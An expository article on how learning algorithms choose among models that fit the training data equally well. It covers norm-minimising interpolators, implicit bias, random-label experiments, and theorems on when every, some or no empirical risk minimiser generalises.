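# How a learning algorithm chooses among models that fit the training data equally well

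## Why the training data leave the fitted model undetermined

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions match a set of examples with known answers. With many examples and few parameters, there is usually one best setting. A model is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters that many different settings fit the training examples equally well, as is the case for many neural networks. These settings can give different answers on inputs outside the training set, but the training procedure returns only one of them, so something other than the examples must determine which one. Researchers disagree about what this is and how much it matters for accuracy on new data. They have exact answers for linear models, but only partial theorems and experiments for neural networks.

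### From a loss to a learning rule

A learner starts from n training examples, each a pair of an input x and a correct answer y. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use mangoes on a market stall: x holds two numbers, colour and softness, and y records whether the mango was good. A model f turns an input into a prediction f(x), and the loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For yes-or-no questions the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For numerical answers the usual choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². The average over the training examples is the empirical risk:

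empirical risk of f = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

People who use a model care about its population risk, the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. This risk can't be computed because nobody knows that distribution. As Belkin explains in *Fit without fear* (2021), the standard approach is to minimise the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss on the training data.

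The learner chooses only from its hypothesis class, the set of models it may return. For a neural network, this is every function that some setting of the weights computes. Any model with the lowest empirical risk in the class is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM. If the class is rich enough, the minimiser is an interpolator, which reproduces every training answer exactly in regression, or puts every training example in the right class in classification.

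Two programmers can both minimise the empirical risk and return different models. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that anyone who implements empirical risk minimisation must also decide which class to search and how to break ties, and the rule does not specify how to break them. This matters little when the class is small. A linear regression with at least as many independent examples as weights has a unique minimiser, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, only has to get there at a reasonable speed. With more weights than examples, two optimisers can both reach zero training loss and still perform very differently on new data, as Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues note in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020). Because interpolators have identical training scores, any comparison between them has to rest on the population risk. *A Regularization-Sharpness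 Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) starts from this point.

### Every solution of a linear regression

In linear regression it is possible to write down all the interpolators at once. The model has p weights, one for each number in the input, and its prediction is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The n training inputs form the rows of a data matrix X, and their answers form a column y. The weights w fit the data perfectly when Xw = y, which is a system of n linear equations in the p unknown entries of w. If n is smaller than p and no input is a linear combination of the others, the system has infinitely many solutions for any y.

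If w and w′ are two of these solutions, subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the answers and leaves X(w′ − w) = 0. The difference z = w′ − w is therefore perpendicular to every training input x (z·x = 0), which means it lies in the null space of X. Conversely, adding any null-space vector to a solution leaves the training predictions unchanged. The interpolators are therefore exactly the vectors obtained by adding a null-space vector to one solution, as Sutherland (2024) proves in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*. The null space has p − n dimensions, so a regression with 100 examples and 1,000 weights has 900 independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting the training error.

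Whether such a move affects a new prediction depends on the new input. We can write that input as a + b, where a lies in the span of the training inputs and b is perpendicular to all of them. Since z·a = 0, adding z to the weights changes the prediction by z·b. All interpolators therefore give the same prediction when b is zero. Otherwise their predictions can differ by any amount, because b itself belongs to the null space, and adding t times b to the weights shifts the prediction by t times the squared length of b. When p is much larger than n, b is almost always nonzero unless the inputs lie in some special subspace.

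### One training point and three norms

Suppose there are two weights and a single training example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The interpolators are the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so every interpolator has the form

w = (1, 2) + t(2, −1) = (1 + 2t, 2 − t)

for some number t. One natural way to choose is to ask for the smallest weights, but "smallest" has no meaning without a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

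The squared ℓ2 norm of w is (1 + 2t)² + (2 − t)² = 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0, where the weights are (1, 2). The ℓ1 norm is |1 + 2t| + |2 − t|. Between t = −1/2 and t = 2 it equals 3 + t, which decreases as t decreases. Below t = −1/2 it equals 1 − 3t, which increases as t decreases, so the minimum is at t = −1/2, with weights (0, 2.5). The ℓ∞ norm is the larger of |1 + 2t| and |2 − t|. It is smallest at t = 1/3, where the two are equal and the weights are (5/3, 5/3).

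Now take the new input (2, −1). The prediction there is 2(1 + 2t) − (2 − t) = 5t.

| Norm minimised | Weights | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 5/3 |

All three models fit the training example perfectly, but their predictions for the new input (2, −1) differ even in sign. This input is an extreme case because it lies wholly in the null space. On (2, 4), which is twice the training input (1, 2), all three predict 10. On (3, 1), the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1), they predict 5, 2.5 and 20/3.

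Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works the same problem at a fifth of the scale and gives a picture for the zero in the ℓ1 answer. Imagine the region of all weights up to a certain norm, and let it grow until it touches the line of solutions. For ℓ2 the region is a disc, which tends to touch at a point where both weights are nonzero. For ℓ1 it is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and a corner is often what touches first. (For ℓ∞ it is a square with corners on the diagonals, hence the two equal weights.)

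The data provide no basis for choosing among these models. If the process that produced the 5 does not depend on the first input number, only the ℓ1 model is right. If the true weights are (5, 0), which also fit the data, the correct answer at (2, −1) is 10, and all three models give a different answer.

A tie-breaking rule is whatever selects one of the many minimisers. The rule is explicit when somebody states it, usually as a penalty on large weights. In this example, minimising the squared loss plus λ times the squared ℓ2 norm gives the weights (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 1 the model predicts about 4.17 on the training point, so it no longer fits exactly, but the weights approach (1, 2) as λ shrinks towards zero. The rule is implicit when it is a by-product of training. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, also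 ends at (1, 2) if it starts from zero, even though the loss includes no penalty on large weights. The tendency of a training procedure to reach some minimisers rather than others is called implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. Zhao cautions that, despite the second name, this preference may help or hurt, depending on the data and the model.

### Ties that do not matter

In a linear model, different weights always give different functions. Neural networks have an additional, harmless kind of non-uniqueness because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units (the network's intermediate computing elements) together with their weights changes the parameter vector but leaves the output the same on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a large part of the redundancy in network parameters to symmetries like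 this one.

Many networks also allow rescaling. A common hidden unit, the ReLU, computes max(0, u), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The expressions 3·max(0, 2x) and 1·max(0, 6x) are the same function of x, so multiplying the weight going into a unit by 3 and dividing the weight coming out by 3 doesn't change the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that swapping works for any type of unit, but rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped units such as the sigmoid and tanh.

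Two networks that differ only in these ways give the same output on every input. Rescaling does change the norm of the parameters, so the same function can have different parameter norms. The choice that affects predictions is between functions that agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs.

### When there is no minimiser to return

In classification, let the labels be +1 and −1, and let a linear model predict the sign of w·x. The usual training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w puts every training example on its correct side. Doubling that w changes no prediction but lowers the loss. The loss on an example is 0.31 when y w·x = 1, 0.13 when it is 2, and about 0.00005 when it is 10, but it never reaches zero. No finite w therefore attains the infimum of the loss, and gradient descent drives the norm of w to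 infinity. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) starts from this fact.

The sign of w·x, however, depends only on the direction of w, so the tie is between directions. If the training point (1, 2) has the label +1, the three answers from the regression, (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all give directions that classify it correctly, and scaling any of them up moves the loss towards zero. On the new input (2, −1), direction (1, 2) lands exactly on the boundary, (0, 1) predicts −1 and (1, 1) predicts +1. The smallest norm can't be used to choose among them, because every norm keeps growing as the loss falls. The usual counterpart is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. The Euclidean margins for these directions are 2.24, 2 and 2.12, respectively.

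Different models can fit the training data equally well even when there are no more weights than examples. Vaswani and colleagues observe that infinitely many hyperplanes can separate a dataset for which regression would have only one solution.

### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory long gave theorists a reason not to worry about ties between models that fit the training data equally well. Capacity measures how flexibly a hypothesis class can fit arbitrary labels. Classical bounds limit the gap between population risk and empirical risk to roughly the square root of the ratio of capacity to n, the number of training examples, and they hold for every model in the class at once. If capacity is small compared with n, every model that minimises empirical risk therefore has close to the lowest population risk in the class, and the choice among them matters little.

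In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, first circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Without regularisers (penalties and similar devices against overfitting), its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The networks also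 fitted images of pure noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain the result. It shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any outputs on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

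Both runs used the same hypothesis class and reached the same training accuracy, but their test accuracies differed by 76 points. Hypothesis class and training accuracy alone therefore cannot explain how well a model generalises. Test accuracy also varied among networks that were trained on the true labels without regularisers and reached 100% training accuracy, from 50.51% for a network with one hidden layer to 85.75% for Inception.

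Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label results count against the view that the optimiser reaches only a small and simple part of the class, which would make the effective capacity low. If the reachable part were simple, training error would have to stay close to true error, and the unavoidable failure on random labels would already have shown up in training. Explicit regularisation does not supply the missing restriction either. Adding data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on the ℓ2 norm) raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and with weight decay alone the network still fitted random labels.

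The classical theorems still hold, because their guarantees cover only classes of limited capacity. Belkin also thinks the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the data, for instance through the margin. He finds later work on noisy labels more damaging to such bounds. If a fraction q of the labels in a two-class problem is random, no classifier can have a population risk below q/2, yet an interpolator has zero training error. At q = 0.8, a bound on the gap between population risk and training error must lie between 0.4 and 0.5 to be true and to show that the interpolator beats guessing, and no known general bound is that tight. Kernel machines, which are linear in a transformed version of the input, nevertheless interpolated such data and came close to the best achievable risk.

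### What might break the tie

Zhang and colleagues ask whether all minimisers in linear regression generalise equally well and, if not, what distinguishes them. The curvature of the loss can't explain a difference between interpolators in a linear model because it is the same at all of them, though many people suspect that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

One possibility is that a stated criterion, such as the smallest norm or the widest margin, determines the choice among models that fit the data equally well. Belkin proposes a general version, which is to choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, under some suitable notion of smoothness.

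The training algorithm, its starting point and the way the model is parameterised may also determine which model is chosen. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) examines which minimum each optimiser reaches and whether a norm or similar quantity describes that minimum. If one does, the algorithm is applying a selection criterion that nobody explicitly specified. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) expresses doubt that such a simple description will always exist for networks with many layers.

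The remaining possible explanation is that most interpolators of a given problem predict well, so even a blind choice will usually succeed. Theorists study this through Guess and Check, a procedure that draws parameters at random until a draw fits the training data. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) analyses the procedure in a setting where overfitting solutions exist but good algorithms avoid them. Chen and El Alaoui proved in *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) that, for two simple models of linearly classified data, all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating classifiers have nearly the same population risk. The risk of a randomly drawn interpolator is therefore predictable in these models, though not necessarily low.

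## What has been proved: problems where every minimiser works, where only some do, and where none does

Whether the choice among minimisers affects accuracy depends on the learning problem. On some problems, every empirical risk minimiser predicts well once it has enough examples. On others, some minimisers predict well but some with the same training error never do. A third group of problems can be learned by a different kind of algorithm but not by any minimiser.

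Most theorems about this define success the same way. Given an error ε and a failure probability δ, a learner succeeds with n examples if, for every data distribution, the model it returns has population risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. Its sample complexity is the smallest n such that it succeeds with any number of examples from n upward. In the realisable case, some model in the class makes no mistakes, so the minimisers are the interpolators, also called consistent models. In the agnostic case, there may be no perfect model, so ε bounds the excess risk, which is the gap between the returned model's population risk and the lowest in the class.

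### Problems where every minimiser works

Suppose a learner chooses from N yes-or-no classifiers, one of which is perfect. A classifier whose error rate exceeds ε gets n random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such classifier fits all n examples is therefore at most N e^(−εn), which is no more than δ once n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, 245 examples are enough. With probability at least 99.5%, every classifier that fits them all has an error rate of at most 5%, so it doesn't matter how the learner breaks ties.

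Most interesting classes are infinite, and for these the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) takes the place of ln N. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of answering yes or no on them, some classifier in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. One example is the class of classifiers that answer yes inside some upright rectangle in the plane and no outside it. This class shatters four points arranged in a diamond but no set of five, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth. Its VC dimension is therefore 4. A class with finite VC dimension v can label n points in only about nᵛ ways, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible ones when n is large, so a version of the counting argument still works.

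Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, restate the classical result for the realisable case. Up to constant factors, no learner of any kind can manage with fewer than

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, and no ERM learner needs more than

(v ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Two programmers who break ties in opposite ways can thus differ by a factor of order ln(1/ε), which is about 3 when the error ε is 5% and 7 when it is 0.1%.

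A small example shows that some consistent learners do incur the logarithmic factor. Suppose each classifier labels exactly one whole number "yes", the inputs are drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, and the correct label for all of them is "no". The classifier that labels 101 "yes" then makes no errors. A consistent learner may choose any number it has not seen. If it chooses one between 1 and 100 whenever it can, its error stays at 1% until all 100 numbers have been drawn, which takes 519 draws on average. A learner that chooses 101 has no error from the start. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, list the class of single whole numbers among those where the error of the worst ERM learner falls like log(n)/n instead of 1/n. They also recall that a better tie-breaking rule cannot remove the logarithm in general, because it is part of the best guarantee available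 to proper learners, which always return a member of the class. Only improper learners avoid it. In the agnostic case, every ERM learner has the best possible worst-case sample complexity up to a constant, so tie-breaking can improve it by at most a constant factor.

This near-equality depends on judging one returned model by its average error on fresh data. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes a fill-in-the-blank game in which it fails. An adversary picks n points and labels them in agreement with some rectangle. The learner sees all the labels except one, chosen at random, and has to fill it in. A learner that picks an arbitrary consistent rectangle can be wrong every time, because it may pick a different rectangle for each blank and only its answer at the blank counts. A learner that picks the smallest rectangle around the points it sees labelled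 yes errs only if the hidden label belongs to one of the at most four points that set the rectangle's sides, so its error is at most 4/n.

Ties can also be harmless when there are many labels. *Learning a Group Element from Its Action* (Li, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs (x, gx), where g is an unknown member of a group. A group is a set of reversible transformations that includes the reverse of each member and the combination of any two. One example is working out how somebody shuffled a deck from the new positions of a few cards.

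A simpler case shows why ties do no harm. Suppose there are d pairs of objects, and g swaps the two members of some pairs and leaves the other pairs unchanged. One example from a pair shows what g does to both members, so every consistent model is right about the pairs already seen and can err only on the rest. Now draw n + 1 examples and treat the last as the test. A mistake is possible only if no other example comes from the same pair as the last one. At most d of the draws can be the only one from their pair, and each draw is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a mistake is at most d/(n + 1). With 10 pairs and 199 training examples, that is 5%, however the learner breaks ties.

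Li proves the same bound for every group acting on a countable set, with d replaced by the height H. The height is the size of the largest set of points such that, for each point, some member of the group moves it while leaving the others in place. Every consistent learner has an expected error of at most H/(n + 1). If the group can send each point to only finitely many places, H is finite and at least 2, and n is at least max(2, H − 1), then no learner can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a factor of 16. Here the training inputs confine the errors of all consistent models to the same region, whereas in most multiclass problems the region where a consistent model errs depends on which model the learner has chosen.

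### Problems where only some minimisers work

Daniely and colleagues proved that the guarantee for all ERM learners fails once there are many labels. Their example uses a set X of inputs, say 1,000 of them. A label is either a subset of X or the special label *. For every subset A, the class contains the model

f_A(x) = A if x is in A, and * otherwise.

A single training label other than * identifies the model, because that label is the set A. Models tie only when every training label is *. In that case, any f_A whose set contains none of the training inputs has zero training error.

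In that situation the good learner returns f_∅, the model of the empty set, which outputs * on every input. The bad learner returns f_A, where A is the set of all inputs not in the training set. Suppose the inputs are 1 to 4, and the training set consists of 1 and 2, both labelled *. The good learner predicts * for 3 and 4, while the bad learner predicts the label {3, 4} for both.

The good learner's guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let f_A be the true model. If any training input lies in A, the learner sees the label A and returns f_A, which is perfect. Otherwise it returns f_∅, which errs exactly on the inputs in A. Its error can therefore reach ε only if A has probability at least ε and all n examples missed it, and the probability of that is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). This is no more than δ once

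n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, the bound is 20 × ln 200, or 106 examples. It does not depend on the number of inputs.

Suppose the true model is f_∅, so that every label is *, and one input has probability 0.9 while the other 999 share the remaining 0.1 equally. The bad learner errs on every rare input that is missing from its training set. After 999/(6 × 0.05) = 3,330 examples, it has drawn a rare input about 333 times, with some repeats, and its expected error is still about 7%, falling to 5% only after about 6,900 examples. If X is infinite, the good learner's bound stays at 106 examples, but no number of examples is enough for the bad learner to succeed on every distribution.

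Two generalisations of the VC dimension measure this gap. Each is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a model for every way of choosing between two kinds of label at each input. For the Natarajan dimension, these are two specified labels. For the graph dimension, they are one specified label and any other label. Both equal the VC dimension when there are only two labels. In the example, the graph dimension is 1,000, because f_A outputs * outside A and another label inside it, and A can be any subset. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because any two labels at an input include at least one set, and once a model outputs a set at one input, that set determines its outputs at all the others.

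Up to constants, every learner needs at least (Natarajan dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Daniely and colleagues show that the worst ERM learner needs at least (graph dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, again up to constants, whenever the Natarajan dimension is at least 2. Their bad learner has the same lower bound. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, or 15.5 times for ten labels, so the spread between ERM learners is limited when there are few labels. The limit is much looser in the 1,000-input example, which has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 labels.

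Daniely and colleagues conclude from the example that, roughly, a good ERM learner considers few hypotheses for each possible truth. If the truth is f_A, the good learner only ever returns f_A or f_∅. If the truth is f_∅, the bad learner may return a different wrong model for every set of training inputs, and the data have to rule out all of them. To make the principle precise, they prove a theorem about training the algorithm on every possible half of 2n inputs labelled by the true model. If the resulting models never label the 2n inputs in more than Π different ways, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most 12 ln(2Π/δ)/n. The bad learner errs by predicting labels that appear in no training example. The theorem implies that ERM learners that predict only labels present in the training set do about as well as the Natarajan dimension allows, up to logarithmic factors.

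The same split can appear in regression with ordinary labels. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, start from the histogram, which divides the input space into equal cubic cells and predicts the average training answer in each. A histogram does not usually interpolate, so they inflate it by changing its prediction in a tiny cube around each training input to match the training answer there. Suppose one cell holds two training points, with answers 0.8 and 0.2. The inflated histogram predicts 0.5 throughout the cell, except for a narrow spike up to 0.8 and a narrow dip to 0.2.

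The overrides work on top of any histogram. A model that predicts −0.5 throughout the same cell, with spikes up to 0.8 and 0.2, also has zero training error, but it predicts −0.5 for almost every new input. Mücke and Steinwart prove that some interpolating minimisers in this class approach the lowest possible risk for every distribution as the data grow, and that versions of them do so at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. For most distributions, others converge to the negative of the correct function. Excess risk under squared loss is the average squared distance from the correct function, so the excess risk of these models tends to four times the correct function's mean square. If the average answer is 0.5 everywhere, that limit is 1, whereas a model that always predicts 0 has an excess risk of 0.25. Other minimisers converge to the correct function as slowly as one likes.

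Neural networks can imitate inflated histograms. Mücke and Steinwart study ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, whose widths grow in proportion to the number of examples and the number of input dimensions. They give efficient training algorithms that interpolate and learn at near-optimal rates, and other efficient algorithms that interpolate with the same architecture but fail as badly as the reversed histograms. Such an architecture therefore contains both kinds of minimiser. Because the algorithms compute the weights from a histogram, they don't show which kind gradient descent would reach.

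### Whether a fixed order of preference is enough

The good learner in the set-label example has a fixed order of preference. It returns f_∅ whenever f_∅ fits the data, and another model otherwise. Ordinary regularisation generalises this by giving each model h a score ψ(h), such as a norm, and returning the model with the lowest score among those that fit the data. This would be a general method for learning if every learnable problem had a suitable score.

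*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) showed that for some learnable problems no minimiser works. Its example keeps only the models f_A whose set A contains half of the inputs, which removes f_∅. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, A is a random set of 500 of them, and the training inputs come from outside A, so that all labels are *. After 100 different inputs, the training data show only that these 100 are outside A. The learner must return some f_B where B contains 500 of the other 900 inputs, and on average 222 of those 500 lie outside A. Its expected error is therefore 222/500, or 44%, whichever consistent model it chooses. A learner that may answer * everywhere, even though no model in the class does so, needs only (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, as before. In an infinite version of the problem, no proper learner succeeds with any number of examples, so no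 ERM learner does either.

This example does not rule out a weaker idea, the local regulariser, which gives each model h a score ψ(h, x) that also depends on the test input x. At each test input, the learner predicts with the consistent model that has the lowest score. It may use different models for different inputs, so the combined predictor need not belong to the class. The scores are fixed before any data arrive, and the learner uses the data only to rule out inconsistent models. Asilis and colleagues asked in 2024 whether every learnable multiclass problem can be learned with a local regulariser.

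Near-optimal learners do exist for all such problems, but they are less restricted in how they use the data. The one-inclusion learner, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz analysed, plays the fill-in-the-blank game. It lists every way in which some model in the class could label all n inputs, including the one with the hidden label. For each place where the blank could be, it groups the labellings that differ only there and picks one member of each group as its guess. A given labelling causes an error in every group where the learner picked a different member, so the learner chooses its guesses to minimise the largest number of errors that any labelling causes. Dughmi recasts this choice as bipartite matching, which pairs members of one collection with members of another, in this case partly labelled datasets with their completions. The resulting error is at most twice the best achievable in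 the game. Each guess depends on the whole collection of inputs, which a score fixed in advance cannot take into account.

In 2025 Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi proved that, for some learnable class, no local regulariser can match this in the fill-in-the-blank game. But their proof forces an error at a single hidden point, which might hardly ever occur in random data. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) closed this gap with a class built from tournaments. Each input is a table of results for q players who have all played each other once. Each model is a pair of players and predicts the winner of their match.

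This class is easy to learn. If two different names appear among the training labels, they are the pair. If only one name appears, the learner always predicts that name. The probability that its error exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−εn), so 120 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005.

To defeat a local regulariser, let the true pair be Ann and some opponent, and let the inputs be random tournaments in which Ann beats that opponent. Every label is then "Ann". The consistent models are the true pair and any other pair containing Ann in which she won every time. Each other pair containing Ann is consistent with n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so when there are about 2ⁿ players, about one of these pairs is expected to be consistent. In a new tournament, the learner errs if the consistent pair with the lowest score is a match that Ann lost. To rule this out, the scores at each tournament would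 have to be lower for the matches Ann won than for those she lost, and the same would have to hold for every other player, because any of them might be in Ann's position. But if Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Cy and Cy beats Ann, then Ann–Bob must score lower than Cy–Ann, Cy–Ann lower than Bob–Cy, and Bob–Cy lower than Ann–Bob, which is impossible.

A quarter of all triples in a random tournament form such a cycle. Hou adds up the resulting errors and finds that, for every local regulariser and for arbitrarily large training sets, some true pair leads to an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%. To produce this error with 20 examples, the class must have more than half a million players, and the number roughly doubles with each further example. The theorem applies to scores that ignore the training set. It does not cover a broader scheme, also proposed by Asilis and colleagues, in which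 the scores may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels.

### Problems where no minimiser works

In the class of half-size sets, minimisers fail because the safe answer lies outside the class. They can also fail when a proper learner, one that must choose its answer from the class, succeeds. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that see only examples whose correct answer is yes but are judged on their mistakes on all inputs. They prove that some classes can be learned by a deterministic proper learner, but not by one that always fits all its training examples.

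One of their classes shows how this can happen. Each model is a set of whole numbers that get the answer yes, and the permitted sets are {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. Suppose the training set contains a single 2 and is otherwise all 1s. The consistent sets are those of the form {1, 2, i}, and a deterministic minimiser has to pick some definite i, say 7. If half of all inputs are 7s and their correct answer is no, its error is 50%. An adversary who knows the rule can arrange this for any n, by making 2 so rare that about 37% of training sets contain exactly one. The learner that Ben-David and colleagues propose ignores a number that occurs only a few times. It returns {1} here, gets its one training example of a 2 wrong, and loses little because 2s are rare. If 1 and 2 are both common and no other number has appeared, it sets i to the number of 1s in the training set,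 which varies enough between training sets that no wrong i comes up often. (A learner with access to random numbers could instead draw i from a long list and stay consistent.)

The most thoroughly studied failures of this kind come from stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a parameter vector w of length at most 1. Each example z has a loss f(w, z) that is convex in w, so the loss halfway between two vectors is at most the average of their losses. Convexity makes every local minimum global, which makes minimisers easy to find. Moving w by a distance r changes the loss by at most r. Several algorithms achieve an excess risk of order 1/√n on every such problem, however many parameters it has. The worst ERM learner has a far weaker guarantee. With p parameters, its excess risk is of order p/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, which is not a useful guarantee once p exceeds n.

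That bound leaves open whether a better choice among the minimisers would help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had constructed a problem with a single, bad minimiser, but it needed a number of parameters exponential in n, and solutions with a training loss very slightly above the minimum still predicted well. Feldman later showed that some minimisers can fail when the number of parameters is proportional to n, and asked whether all of them can. Tal Burla and Roi Livni proved in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that they can. For every n there is a problem with 6n parameters where, with probability at least one half over the training set, the minimiser is unique and its excess risk is at least a constant that does not shrink as n grows. Every solution whose training loss is within a margin of order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also has at least this excess risk. In that case,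 neither choosing the minimiser of smallest norm nor drawing one with Guess and Check avoids the excess risk.

Their construction builds on a loss function of Feldman's. Suppose there are 2n equally likely examples, so that a training set of n leaves at least half of them unseen. A list gives each possible example a plus or a minus, and an error-correcting code maps every such list to a direction in space, keeping the directions well apart. The loss on example i is high if the vector w points along the direction of a list with a plus at i, and otherwise takes its minimum value. One list has a minus at every training example and a plus everywhere else. If w points along its direction, the loss is at its minimum on every training example but high on every unseen one, so w has in effect memorised the training set. At w = 0 the loss is at its minimum on all examples, so Feldman's function has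 good minimisers as well as bad ones.

Burla and Livni eliminate the good minimisers by adding a second block of parameters, called the message. Part of the new loss on example i falls as the message comes to record i, so minimising the training loss writes the identity of the training examples into the message. Another convex term penalises the message, but the penalty drops when the first block of w points along the direction that memorises that training set. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique. Its message records the training set and, because of the penalty, its first block points along the memorising direction. Simple random noise in the loss would not have been enough, because the bad direction depends on the training set and noise chosen in advance cannot favour it.

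The constant in the theorem is small. Even for the exact minimiser, the proof's lower bound on the excess risk is below 0.01, on losses that can vary by as much as 2 over the permitted vectors. The result still matters because this bound does not shrink as n grows, while the excess risk of other algorithms goes to zero on the same problem.

One of those algorithms is regularised minimisation, here with a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of w. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so replacing one training example moves the solution only slightly. This stability keeps the excess risk on the penalised objective to order 1/(λn). The penalty changes the objective by at most λ/2, so setting λ to 1/√n makes both errors of order 1/√n. With a much smaller λ, the solution approaches the exact minimiser and stability no longer guarantees a small excess risk.

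Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate if it makes a single pass over the data, taking one step per example. Each step then uses the gradient of the loss on a fresh example, which on average equals the gradient of the population risk. The algorithm therefore minimises the population risk directly, and its training loss need not end up near the minimum.

### Gradient descent run too long

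Ordinary gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, so with enough small steps it can come arbitrarily close to the training minimum. In this setting it starts from zero, moves w back to length 1 whenever a step takes it beyond that, and returns the average of all its positions. With step size η and T steps, its training loss ends up within order η + 1/(ηT) of the minimum. A bound by Bassily and colleagues limits the gap between its training loss and its population risk to order η√T + ηT/n. With T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), all four terms are at most of order 1/√n, so gradient descent learns.

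As training continues, ηT grows and the training loss keeps falling. Burla and Livni prove that for every choice of η and T with ηT above √n, there is a problem with 6n parameters where the excess risk is at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5). The table shows this for n = 10,000, omitting constant factors and assuming steps small enough that the terms η and η√T don't matter.

| ηT | Training loss above its minimum | Excess risk on the hardest problems, at least | Upper bound on the gap between training loss and population risk |
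|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | no useful bound |

Each improvement in training loss beyond the first row weakens the worst-case guarantee on new data. Previous lower bounds of this kind required a training time exponential in n, so one could dismiss them as irrelevant to any real run. The new bound requires only polynomial time, although it does not match the upper bound in the middle rows.

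These results support stopping short of exact minimisation, by adding a penalty, making a single pass over the data or ending training early. Burla and Livni argue more generally that convexity makes learning possible, but that minimising the training loss is not enough to achieve it and the algorithm has to be designed for the purpose. They add that no one has fully explained why the successful algorithms work, since neither implicit bias nor regularisation accounts for all the known cases.

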